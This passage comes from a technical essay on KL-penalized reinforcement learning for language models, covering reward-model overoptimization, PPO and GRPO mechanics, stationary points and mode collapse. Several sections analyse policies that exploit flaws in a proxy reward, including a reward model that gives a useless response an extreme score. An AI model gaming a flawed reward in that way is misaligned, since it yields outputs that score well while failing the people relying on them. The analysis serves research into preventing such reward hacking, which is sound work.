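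Both the rise and the fall took far more KL under RL than under best-of-n. The KL of best-of-n grows roughly as log n, whereas the KL of unpenalized RL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The KL on the ideal path with normally distributed rewards is also quadratic, at σ²t²/2, so quadratic growth alone doesn't show waste. RL is wasteful because the reward rises so little for the KL it uses. Gao and his co-authors note that changes unrelated to the reward can raise the KL without raising either score. These changes can accumulate in RL because each update starts from the previous policy, while best-of-n always selects from the reference model's own responses. The true difference may be even larger than the published one, since the formula they used for best-of-n's KL is an upper bound.

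When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. RL began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but peaked at a higher gold reward. They concluded that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

In the remaining experiment, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a 1.2-billion-parameter proxy with several KL penalties. The gold score depended only on the KL that the policy had reached, as it does on the ideal path. A penalty made the gold score level off earlier, so they described its effect as akin to early stopping.

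It also implies that proxy reward should depend only on KL. But the penalized runs had higher proxy reward at the same KL, so the unpenalized runs must have fallen short of the proxy's frontier. The team warned that their finding about gold reward might be sensitive to hyperparameters. They also noted that PPO slows the growth of KL even without an explicit penalty, because it limits how far each update moves from a recent policy.

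### Reward and the square root of KL

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had published related measurements in April 2022, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The paper found the square-root relation described earlier in policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. When all sizes trained against the same reward model, the lines of reward against the square root of KL were roughly parallel. Bai and colleagues suggested that a cheap run with a small model could help predict the reward of a large one.

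"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" used a KL coefficient β of 0.001, and the KL typically stayed below 100 nats. The penalty therefore typically took less than 0.1 points off the reward, and the paper suggests it might be unnecessary. A one-point difference in reward multiplies the predicted odds of preference by e. The tilted posterior for this β would multiply a response's probability by $e^{1000}$ for each extra point, so it would produce almost nothing but the highest-scoring responses.

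A rough calculation shows how far from that point such a run ends. If scores under the starting model were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy on the frontier at 100 nats would have an effective temperature of 0.07, 70 times the nominal β. A policy below the frontier would have gained less reward at the same 100 nats, so its effective temperature would be higher.

Reward can rise in a straight line against the square root of KL even when a run is not on the frontier. For normally distributed rewards, the frontier is a straight line with slope σ√2, where σ is the standard deviation of reward under the reference model. A method that uses four times the necessary KL at every reward also gives a straight line, with half the slope. The proxy scores in Gao's RL runs were roughly linear too, at least at higher KL, even though RL was much less efficient than best-of-n. Only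 the slope, compared with σ, shows how efficient a run is.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Overoptimization also appears in methods without a separate reward model, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score and found that Gao's RL formula fitted these methods well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in the square root of KL, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, did about as well, so the data don't clearly favor the RL formula over it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that overoptimization persists across RLHF, DPO and selection at inference time.

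Gao and his co-authors found that more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but they could not describe the trend as cleanly as the one for proxy size. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their ceiling on gold reward, described earlier, stops rising once KL passes log(1 + 2qM) for M comparisons. If every response is relevant to the prompt (q = 1), this threshold is 7.6 nats for 1,000 comparisons and 14.5 nats for a million. A thousand times as much data therefore roughly doubles the useful KL and raises the ceiling on gold reward by 38%.

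They tested the rule by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recording each proxy's peak gold reward under best-of-n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variance, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57%. The experiment therefore barely distinguishes the two logarithmic forms. When they added noise that changed a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for that proxy.

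They obtained similar results by reweighting sampled responses exponentially, but they didn't train a policy with RL and leave that to future work. Since RL uses more KL than necessary to reach a given reward, a PPO run that stopped at their limit would probably stop before its gold reward peaked.

### How developers choose the stopping point

The simplest method fixes β in advance and trains until the curves flatten or the compute runs out. A value of β from one project is hard to reuse in another. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) weights the reward by 1 − β and the KL by β, so its β corresponds to β/(1 − β) in the objective used here. For instance, 0.5 becomes 1.

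*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) passes rewards through a log-sigmoid, which flattens high scores. Reaching the same KL then required a smaller β, because moving further from the reference policy raised the reward less. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found that runs with the same reward and β could end at quite different KL depending on the random seed.

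For some experiments they therefore set a target KL and let β vary. After each batch, a controller calculates the relative error (KL − target)/target, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 plus a tenth of the result. With a target of 8 nats and a measured KL of 12, the error of 0.5 is limited to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. That is the maximum increase per update, so doubling β takes at least about 35 updates. If training converges, the policy lies on the frontier at the target KL, and β settles at the slope of the frontier there. But reaching the target doesn't show that training has converged, because a policy can have the target KL without lying on the frontier.

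Another rule stops the run once KL reaches a limit. This works on the ideal path because s only increases and KL increases with it. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a KL overshoot, which cannot happen on the ideal path, and warns that it may trigger an early-stopping rule too soon.

A table of published settings shows how little the bare coefficients have in common.

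| Work | Reward during training | β | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Learned reward, scaled to variance 1 under the reference model | Fixed, or adjusted toward a target | Target of 8 nats for 24 tokens in a sentiment test |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Raw preference score | 0.001 | Typically below 100 nats |
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | Raw proxy score | 0 in all but one experiment | No target |
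| *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, 2024 | Harmlessness reward | Six values from 0.169 to 0.32 | Values of β chosen to match converged KL across methods |

The more direct method is to watch a score that training doesn't optimize. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimized policies against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed early in training but later diverged, and the held-out model gave the lower score. The divergence came later when the reward models were larger. As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, this test can miss errors that both models share. Asking people to compare snapshots of the policy avoids that problem but takes longer and costs more.

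One stopping point may not suit every kind of prompt. In one run by Bai and colleagues, scores on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers had reached the upper tail of the scores in the reward model's training data, while helpfulness scores were still well within the normal range. Some of their earlier policies had answered any sensitive question by recommending professional help, which they attributed to too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

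### When stopping short improves the result

Suppose the rare answer in the running example is wrong, but a faulty reward model gives it a score of 2. The correct answer still scores 1 and the ordinary wrong answer 0. As s increases, accuracy rises from 15% to a peak of 27% at s = 1.39, then falls. A run with β = 0.5 passes this peak at t = 2.4 and converges to 24% accuracy. With β = 0.25, the converged policy is correct only 5% of the time, although its average proxy reward has risen from 0.25 to 1.94. Stopping either run at the peak would give higher accuracy, but training to convergence with β = 0.72 gives the same policy.

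The benefit of stopping early depends on the kind of error in the reward model. Gao et al. analyse a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Each unit of proxy gain then raises the expected gold reward by the gold variance divided by the total variance. If the two variances are equal, half of every proxy gain is a gain in gold reward, however far training goes, so stopping early only loses reward. They attribute the fall in their measured gold scores mainly to optimization moving the policy toward text unlike the reward model's training data.

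Neither early stopping nor the KL penalty protects against rare, extreme errors in the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives a useless response a score of 1,000 when ordinary responses score between 0 and 1, and the reference model produces that response once in a million draws. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 points to the average proxy reward but increases the KL divergence by only 0.08 nats. No practical KL limit would prevent this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues more generally that a KL penalty does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward errors.

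Where the errors are milder, the choice between stopping early and raising β depends mostly on compute. A single run with saved checkpoints covers a range of effective temperatures, and a held-out score can be used to pick among them, while a sweep over β needs a separate converged run for each value. The checkpoints' distributions may be distorted in ways that convergence would have corrected. In Gao's experiments, that correction raised proxy reward but produced no measurable gain in gold reward, which favours stopping early, at least for one proxy size and one set of hyperparameters.

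## Clipping, critics and normalized rewards in PPO and GRPO

A run that stops early is still converging toward the tilted posterior when it ends. PPO and GRPO also contain components that can change the policy training converges to, so that even an endless run would not reach the posterior. We can test for this by finding the policy at which the average update is zero. If a component makes that policy differ from the posterior, it has changed the objective. If not, it affects only how fast or how smoothly training reaches the posterior.

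### One round of PPO

PPO trains two networks. One is the policy. The other, the critic or value function, predicts how much reward is still to come from an unfinished response. Training repeats this round:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the algorithm stores the probability of each token.
2. The reward model scores each response. The algorithm credits the score to the last token and charges every token β times its log-ratio between the policy and the reference model.
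3. The algorithm estimates each token's advantage, which is how much better things went after that token than the critic had predicted.
4. Gradient ascent raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the others, with a limit on each change. The critic trains on the same rewards.
5. Step 4 repeats several times on the same batch.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts and listed more than 20 details of the method. It used batches of 512 responses, four passes over each batch, and β = 0.05.

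If the critic is accurate and the policy is fully flexible, the posterior is a fixed point of this loop. At the posterior, every response's reward minus its KL penalty equals β log Z, which is 0.41 for the three-answer prompt at β = 0.5. The critic predicts this value, so every advantage is zero and no sample changes the policy.

The scoring step can change the target before any optimization. Huang's reward model gives a meaningful score only at the special token that ends a response, so the pipeline assigns −1 to any response that reaches the length limit first. One complete summary printed in the paper, from the model before RL, scored −3.4. With β = 0.05, the tilt multiplies the odds of an unfinished response over that summary by about $e^{48}$. The trained models still learned to end their summaries, since good finished summaries scored well above −1.

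### Errors from the critic

PPO usually computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the critic's prediction before token t. The discount γ shrinks later rewards, and λ sets how much the estimate relies on actual rewards instead of the critic's later predictions. If both equal 1, the later predictions cancel, and the advantage is the sum of the remaining rewards minus $V_t$. An error in $V_t$ then adds noise but no bias, because $V_t$ doesn't depend on which token the policy picks next.

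Huang and colleagues used γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, so in a 53-token summary the actual score has a weight of $0.95^{52}$, or 7%, in the first token's advantage, and the critic's predictions at later tokens supply the other 93%. In a 1,000-token solution, the score's weight at the first token is practically zero. If the critic is exact, this weighting does no harm and reduces noise, but an inexact critic changes the policy at which training settles.

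Suppose the first token determines which of the three answers the model gives, and the other 52 tokens follow automatically. If the critic underrates every step toward the rare answer by 0.2, the update at the first token treats that answer as worth 0.81 instead of 1. At β = 0.5, the policy then converges to making the common correct answer 4.4 times as probable as the rare one, instead of three times. More training would remove the critic's error, but the critic gets few examples of an answer that the policy rarely gives.

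Huang and colleagues initialized the critic as a copy of the reward model, whose outputs before the final token are almost always negative, even for good responses. An error that is the same for every continuation does little harm, because it shifts all the advantages by about the same amount. Huang and colleagues also limited how far each update could move the critic's predictions, which slows the correction of errors but doesn't change what the critic converges to.

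Discounting changes where the policy settles, even with a perfect critic. Suppose γ is 0.99, the common correct answer takes 100 tokens and the rare one takes 10. The reward of 1, discounted back to the first token, is 0.37 for the common answer and 0.91 for the rare one. The policy then settles with the two about equally probable, although their undiscounted rewards are identical and the common one is three times as probable under the reference model. Setting γ to 1 avoids this.

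### Clipping and repeated passes

Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the policy being updated, divided by its probability when the batch was drawn. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

where the clip function limits the ratio to a range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2. On the first pass every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect, and the update is an ordinary policy gradient. Huang and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, partly to keep the first ratios at exactly 1.

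Clipping therefore can't change where a fully flexible policy comes to rest. At the posterior all advantages are zero, so there is nothing to clip, and anywhere else the first pass still pushes the policy in the right direction. But clipping does slow training. If each answer were a single token whose ratio stayed within the range, raising the probability of the common correct answer from 0.15 to its target of 0.49 would take at least seven rounds.

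The limit still allows large changes in the probability of long responses. If each of 53 tokens became 20% more probable in one round, the whole response would become about 16,000 times as probable. The ratio can also leave the range, because the objective is flat beyond the limit and doesn't pull the ratio back, as Lian (2025) explains in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*.

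If the network can't represent the posterior, the advantages at its best reachable policy cancel only on average. The later passes clip some of them and not others, which can disturb this cancellation by an amount that depends on the network and the learning rate.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested training without clipping. The method first estimates β log Z for each prompt from eight responses sampled from the reference policy. It then trains the policy by least squares to make β times the log-ratio equal the reward minus β log Z, an equation the posterior satisfies. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 76.2% on a standard mathematics test, against 74.4% with PPO and 73.2% with GRPO, while at 1.5 billion parameters the three methods were within a point of each other. Clipping seems dispensable in that setting,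 though the method also differed from PPO in several other ways. Brantley and colleagues used β = 0.5 for the estimate but 0.001 for training. On fresh samples the estimate acts only as a baseline, so the mismatch adds noise but the target remains the posterior for β = 0.001.

### Whitening rewards and advantages

PPO implementations commonly whiten the advantages over a whole batch, which means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation σ. Subtracting the average is harmless. Dividing by σ is also harmless when the KL penalty is already part of the reward, because the reward and the penalty are scaled by the same factor. If the algorithm divides only the reward by σ, the effective temperature becomes βσ and drifts as σ changes during training.

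Whitening affects the end of a training run even when the KL penalty is included in the advantages. Near the posterior, the raw advantages shrink toward zero, but dividing by their standard deviation scales them back up to about 1, along with any sampling noise. The policy then keeps moving around the posterior at a distance set mainly by the learning rate.

Whitening the rewards themselves is riskier. The optional version that Huang and colleagues describe divides by the standard deviation s but restores the average m afterwards, so a token reward v becomes

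$$\frac{v}{s}+m\Big(1-\frac{1}{s}\Big)$$

Every token thus receives the same constant. If responses differ in length and the calculation excludes padding, the constant acts as a penalty on each token. For 50-token responses with a score of 4.5 on the last token and zero elsewhere, m is 0.09 and s is 0.63, and adding ten tokens has the same effect as losing a third of a point on the reward model's scale. In the ablation by Huang and colleagues, reward whitening made summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, but summaries of equal length did about equally well with or without it. The constant may account for part of the shortening, although they don't offer this explanation.

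### The ablations of 2024

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) added components to basic PPO one at a time. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for dialogue and a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama for programming. The programming reward was 10 if the code passed every test and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Dialogue reward | Introductory coding problems solved in 5 attempts | Contest problems solved in 1,000 attempts |
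|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + averaged reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

The dialogue scores barely moved after the first step, while the coding scores more than doubled. Basic PPO left the coding model far worse than its starting point. This looks like an optimization failure, because no policy on the optimal frontier has a lower reward than the reference model. However, the test problems were new, and the chance of solving a problem in several attempts also depends on how varied the attempts are. Advantage normalization and larger batches mostly fixed the problem. Part of the improvement may have come from the smaller steps that normalization produces when rewards are as large as 10, and a lower learning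 rate could also have made the steps smaller. Unlike these two additions, the averaged reference model changes the optimization target.

Xu and colleagues added the components cumulatively, so their separate effects can't be read from the table. The models are also old, and most later work on reasoning uses GRPO or a related method.

### GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation

GRPO drops the critic. It draws G responses to the same prompt, usually 8 or 16, and gives every token of response i the advantage

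$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. It clips ratios as PPO does. Its KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, so the division by σ doesn't touch it.

With a 0/1 reward and a large group, σ is √(p(1−p)), where p is the policy's current success rate on the prompt. Dividing the reward by σ multiplies it by 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. Each prompt then has its own temperature, β√(p(1−p)), which changes as the policy improves.

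To find the point of rest, suppose that training follows the exact gradient of the KL penalty. Without the division, the policy settles where β times the change in the log-odds of success equals 1, which is the effective-temperature formula from the first section. The division replaces the 1 with the multiplier:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\beta\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

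For the three-answer prompt, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.20, this equation has a solution below 100% only if β is at least 0.90. With a smaller β, the left side is larger at every p, so the policy goes to 100%. At β = 1, the policy settles at 68% accuracy, compared with 40% for the posterior. But if the policy somehow got past 93%, it would continue to 100%, because the left side grows with the square root of the odds of success, while the KL pull grows only with their logarithm.

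The multiplier is smaller in small groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact GRPO update for any group size. If k of G responses are correct, the update is σ = √(k(G−k))/G times the difference between the average gradient direction of the correct responses and that of the wrong ones. Averaging over the possible k gives the mean multiplier. For G = 8, it rises from 1.9 at p = 0.5 to 2.65 as p approaches 0 or 1. In general it can't exceed √(G−1), so the tenfold boost at p = 0.01 needs groups of hundreds. Because the multiplier is bounded and the KL pull isn't, there is always an equilibrium below 100%.

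The accuracies at which each method would come to rest on the three-answer prompt are:

| β | Tilted posterior | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 8 | No division by σ, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 68% | 62% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 100% | 98% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 100% | 99.99% | 89% |

The values in the last column are slightly below the posterior because the group mean includes the response under evaluation. Bay and Yearick note that this multiplies the advantage by (G−1)/G. They treat the factor as part of the learning rate, but when the KL term is outside the advantage, the factor raises the effective β by one seventh for groups of eight.

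All correct answers receive the same average advantage, so the common and rare ones keep their 3 to 1 ratio at the stationary point. With a 0/1 reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore changes the policy's temperature but not its shape. The temperature change differs across prompts. With β = 1 and groups of eight, the effective temperature at the stationary point is 0.53 on a prompt that the reference model solves 20% of the time and 0.39 on one that it solves 80% of the time. The best average trade-off between reward and KL needs the same β on every prompt, so this variation puts the policy below the averaged frontier.

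When rewards are graded, normalization also changes the shape of the effective reward. In a group of two, the normalized advantage is +1 for the better response and −1 for the worse, however small the difference between their rewards. Training then optimizes the probability that a response scores higher than another sample from the same policy, rather than the expected reward.

### A KL charge inside the normalized reward

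A developer can instead subtract a penalty, β times each response's log-ratio, from its reward before GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation. The posterior is then the only stationary point for a fully flexible policy. In any group, the response with the highest penalized reward never gets a negative advantage, and the one with the lowest never gets a positive one. The average update can therefore be zero only if all penalized rewards are equal, which defines the posterior.

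Normalizing the rewards makes updates noisy near the target. Suppose the policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, very close to the posterior for β = 0.5. The rewards after the KL penalty are 0.40 for the wrong answer and 0.42 for the correct ones. After normalization in a large group, the advantages are −1.33 and +0.75, the same as if the rewards were 0 and 1. The policy therefore takes full-sized steps right up to the target and overshoots it. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related lower bound on the error of the normalized gradient estimate, proportional to one over the prompt's reward variance.

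Normalization has another side effect when every answer in a group is correct. The rewards after the KL penalty then differ only through the log-ratios, so dividing by their standard deviation cancels β. The penalty has the same effect on the advantages whether β is 0.5 or 0.001. *EFRame* (2025) describes the same problem for other small additions to the reward, such as a length bonus, which dominate the advantage whenever accuracy doesn't vary within a group.

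### Groups without contrast

When the advantage contains only a 0/1 reward, a group whose answers all score the same contributes nothing, and Bay and Yearick call such a group silent. A group is silent with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With G = 8, this is 17% for the three-answer prompt at the start of training and 92% for a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time. They applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using measured success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. If the loss has a separate KL term, that term still pulls the policy back toward the reference model when a group is silent. The results for groups of eight in the table above include this pull.

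DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces silent groups with mixed ones, and its objective has no KL term. Adding one would bring back the runaway behaviour seen with very large groups. Near 100% accuracy, nearly every mixed group of eight has seven correct answers and one wrong one, so its push on the log-odds stays at about 0.33 while the KL pull fades to zero. At β = 0.5, the policy would again have no equilibrium below 100%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that keeping only mixed groups biases the estimated advantages, and that dividing by σ rescales this bias without removing it. Lian trained models on a number puzzle and got the best results from DAPO with the replacement of silent groups turned off.

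### Training with and without the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known objection to dividing by σ, as one of two biases it identified in GRPO. Dividing by σ gives more weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. Dividing each response's loss by its length boosts each token of a correct answer more when the answer is short, and penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long, so wrong answers grow longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues reported that their alternative, Dr. GRPO, which removes both divisions, used fewer tokens with the same reasoning performance. Because both divisions were removed together, that result doesn't isolate the effect of σ, and the token savings fit the length bias better. They also found the length division in several popular PPO implementations, including some older than GRPO.

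Bay and Yearick isolated the effect of dividing by σ in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable success rate and groups of eight. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the hardest quarter of prompts to an average success rate of 0.99, against 0.88 without the division. But the division also makes updates at least twice as large on average, so some of this advantage may come from faster training alone. The division shifted emphasis only slightly toward prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90%, which received 17.0% of the total gradient with it and 14.3% without it. With very large groups, the formulas predict 24.7% and 13.9%.

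The choice between Dr. GRPO and standard GRPO made little difference in one short test on a real model. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026, hereafter *Prompt Dominance*) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. The average gap between the methods is smaller than the gap between the two Dr. GRPO runs. *Prompt Dominance* reports that every variant was still improving at step 80, so the test compares how fast they learn, not where they converge.

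*SocialRL* (2026) argues that the learning rate can compensate for GRPO's division by σ, because the expected gradient is the ordinary one divided by σ, with an error that shrinks as groups grow. This holds for one prompt at one point in training. A single learning rate can't compensate for a σ that differs between prompts, or for one that rescales the reward but not a separate KL term.

Liu and colleagues set β to zero, and Bay and Yearick leave the KL term out of their analysis. Without a KL penalty, training aims for 100% success on every prompt whether or not GRPO divides by σ, so the division can affect only the path to that goal. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds that dividing by σ can also change where training ends when rewards depend on the other responses in the group, as with a bonus for diversity. It calculates that the final probability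 of an answer moves by as much as 0.19. With groups of four, the predicted probability falls from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695.

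## Good responses that are never sampled

The stationary points of PPO and GRPO are defined by an average over every group of responses the policy could produce. In on-policy training, each update uses only the 8 or 16 responses that the current policy sampled for a prompt. If a good response is never sampled, no update rewards it, even though the tilted posterior gives weight to every possible response.

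Suppose the three-answer prompt also has a fourth answer, which the reference model gives once in a million samples and which earns a reward of 10. At β = 0.5 the tilt multiplies its probability by $e^{20}$, about 485 million. Its weight becomes 485, against 2.28 for the other three answers together, so the posterior gives it 99.5% of the probability. But only one in 62,500 groups of 16 draws from the reference model would include it. If its probability stayed the same and training visited the prompt 1,000 times, the chance of sampling it at least once would be 1.6%.

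A run that never samples the fourth answer converges to the old posterior of 0.35, 0.49 and 0.16. The three sampled answers all have zero advantage there, so the data don't show that a better policy exists. The true maximum of J is 3.09. Exact natural-gradient ascent doesn't depend on sampling, and it gives the fourth answer half the probability by t = 2.5.

The problem is slightly less severe for neural networks than this example suggests. The same parameters determine the probabilities of all responses, so rewarding one response can also raise the probability of similar ones that training hasn't sampled. How far this effect extends is an empirical question.

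### The cost of reweighting samples

The earlier frontier estimate reweighted draws from the reference model toward the posterior, a method called importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that it needs about $e^K$ samples, where K is the KL divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. With $n=e^{K+t}$ samples, the error in estimating the target's average of a function f satisfies

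$$\mathbb{E}\,|I_n-I|\le\|f\|\Big(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{P(\log\rho>K+t/2)}\Big)$$

Here ρ is a response's probability under the target divided by its probability under the sampling distribution, and K is the average of log ρ under the target. I is the true average of f, $I_n$ is its estimate, ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square of f under the target, and P is the probability for a response drawn from the target. With only $e^{K-t}$ samples, the average weight will probably fall well short of its correct value of 1. The threshold of about $e^K$ samples is sharp if log ρ stays close to K under the target.

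For the four-answer prompt, K is 13.7 nats and $e^K$ is about 910,000, close to the million draws needed on average to see the fourth answer once. With a 0/1 reward and β near zero, K is log(1/$p_{\text{ref}}$), so $e^K$ is the average number of attempts needed to get the first correct answer.

The number of samples needed grows quickly with length because KL adds up over tokens. Chatterjee and Diaconis work through an example with coin flips, which can stand for tokens. If the target raises the chance of heads from 50% to 70%, each flip adds 0.082 nats. For 100 flips the total is 8.2 nats, or about 3,700 samples, though this figure is rough because log ρ fluctuates by about 4 nats. For 1,000 flips the total is 82 nats, or about $5\times10^{35}$ samples.

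A sample that is too small may show no sign of it. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that a common check, which estimates the variance from the same samples, can signal convergence at a sample size that doesn't depend on the problem. They suggest using the largest weight's share of the total instead, and accepting the sample when this share averages below, say, 1%. But they also give a counterexample much like the four-answer prompt. In 10,000 draws that miss the fourth answer, the largest weight is only 0.03% of the total, so the sample passes.

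### Moving the sampler in steps

RL needs far fewer samples because it draws each batch from the latest policy instead of the reference model. In the 1,000-flip example, training could raise the chance of heads by two percentage points at a time. Each of the ten policies would have a KL divergence of less than 1 nat from the one before, so a few hundred samples per step would be enough. Particle filters, which Chatterjee and Diaconis discuss in their review of earlier work, are similar. They build samples in stages, periodically copying those with large weights and dropping those with small ones.

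This works only if the reward rises along the way. Rewarding each head gives a signal at every step, but rewarding only 700 or more heads gives none, because a fair coin reaches 700 about once in $10^{37}$ attempts. The fourth answer has the same problem, since nothing between it and the ordinary answers gets a partial reward.

The KL penalty can also pull a policy back from a rare response after training has found it. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, pre-trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used RL to teach it eight-digit sums. The model made its decisive errors at a few "critical tokens", where it treated the longer number as if it had a familiar length. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right token often fell back to its starting level.

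Vassoyan and his co-authors kept the KL penalty but multiplied it at each token by a measure of the pre-trained model's certainty, so that it was weaker where that model was unsure. The resulting model clearly outperformed one trained with the standard penalty. However, the weighting changes the objective, so training no longer aims for the tilted posterior. They acknowledge that it also doesn't help when the pre-trained model is confidently wrong, and they tested it only on arithmetic with an 85-million-parameter model.

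### Why reverse KL tolerates missing regions

By the gap identity, training minimizes KL(π‖$\pi^*$), which averages over the policy's own responses, so responses the policy never samples contribute nothing. Suppose a policy matches the posterior's relative probabilities within a region that holds a fraction m of the posterior's probability, and gives no probability to responses outside it. Each probability within the region is then 1/m times the posterior's, so the divergence is log(1/m). If the posterior has two equal halves and the policy misses one, the divergence is log 2 = 0.69 nats. At β = 0.001, this lowers the penalized reward J by only 0.0007, which a gain of 0.07 percentage points in accuracy would offset.

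Missing the fourth answer leaves m = 0.0047 and lowers J by 5.4 nats, a large loss that can't be detected from the sampled responses. The divergence in the opposite direction, KL($\pi^*$‖π), averages over the posterior's responses and becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any of them. Minimizing it requires samples from the posterior, which training doesn't have.

Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" for this reason, where a mode is a separate region of high probability. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrowing of on-policy RL to this property. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) disagree in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. When they fitted a single bell curve to a target with several modes, reverse KL settled on one of them. But when they fitted a flexible table of probabilities, both forward and reverse KL recovered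 the whole target. This shows that the objective itself doesn't prefer one mode when the policy is flexible. It is weaker evidence about language models, because training can visit every entry of a small table but not every possible response.

### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target instead. Their argument starts from the ratio between any two responses in the posterior:

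$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

With graded rewards and a small β, the second term dominates. On the four-answer prompt, the posterior gives the common correct answer more probability than the fourth answer when β is above 0.755, and less when β is below it. The fourth answer's posterior probability rises from 1.6% at β = 1 to 99.5% at β = 0.5.

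When two answers have equal rewards, the second term is zero, so the posterior keeps the reference model's proportions at every β. If the fourth answer earned a reward of 1 like the other correct answers, the posterior at β = 0.5 would give it a probability of only three in a million. Even unlimited sampling wouldn't raise that probability, because the posterior is itself the optimum. *SAGE* (2026) likewise criticizes RL with a reverse-KL penalty for systematically neglecting rare but correct responses.

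In an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model earned a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2". Across several values of β, all but one of the standard runs settled on a single answer, usually "1", which the base model preferred. The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* says that the objective causes such collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". But the posterior for this task keeps the base model's ratio between the two answers, so a run that settled on "2" can't have reached it. A run that settled on "1" also missed it unless the base model almost never wrote "2". The experiment is therefore better evidence that training missed the posterior than that the posterior is narrow. Without a KL penalty, the initially likelier correct answer can come to dominate through the training dynamics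 alone, as *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows in an idealized model.

Their remedy raises the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely gives, so that all good responses are equally likely under the posterior. In the three-answer example, the rare correct answer's reward becomes 1 + 0.5 × log 3 = 1.55, and both correct answers end at 37%. The method preserved both answers in many of the "1 or 2" runs. On creative writing, it scored 1.45 on a separate reward model and GRPO scored 1.32, but the standard errors were about 0.1, so the gain is uncertain. The bonus applies only to responses in a batch, so it can't recover the fourth answer.

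### Can RL solve what the base model could not?

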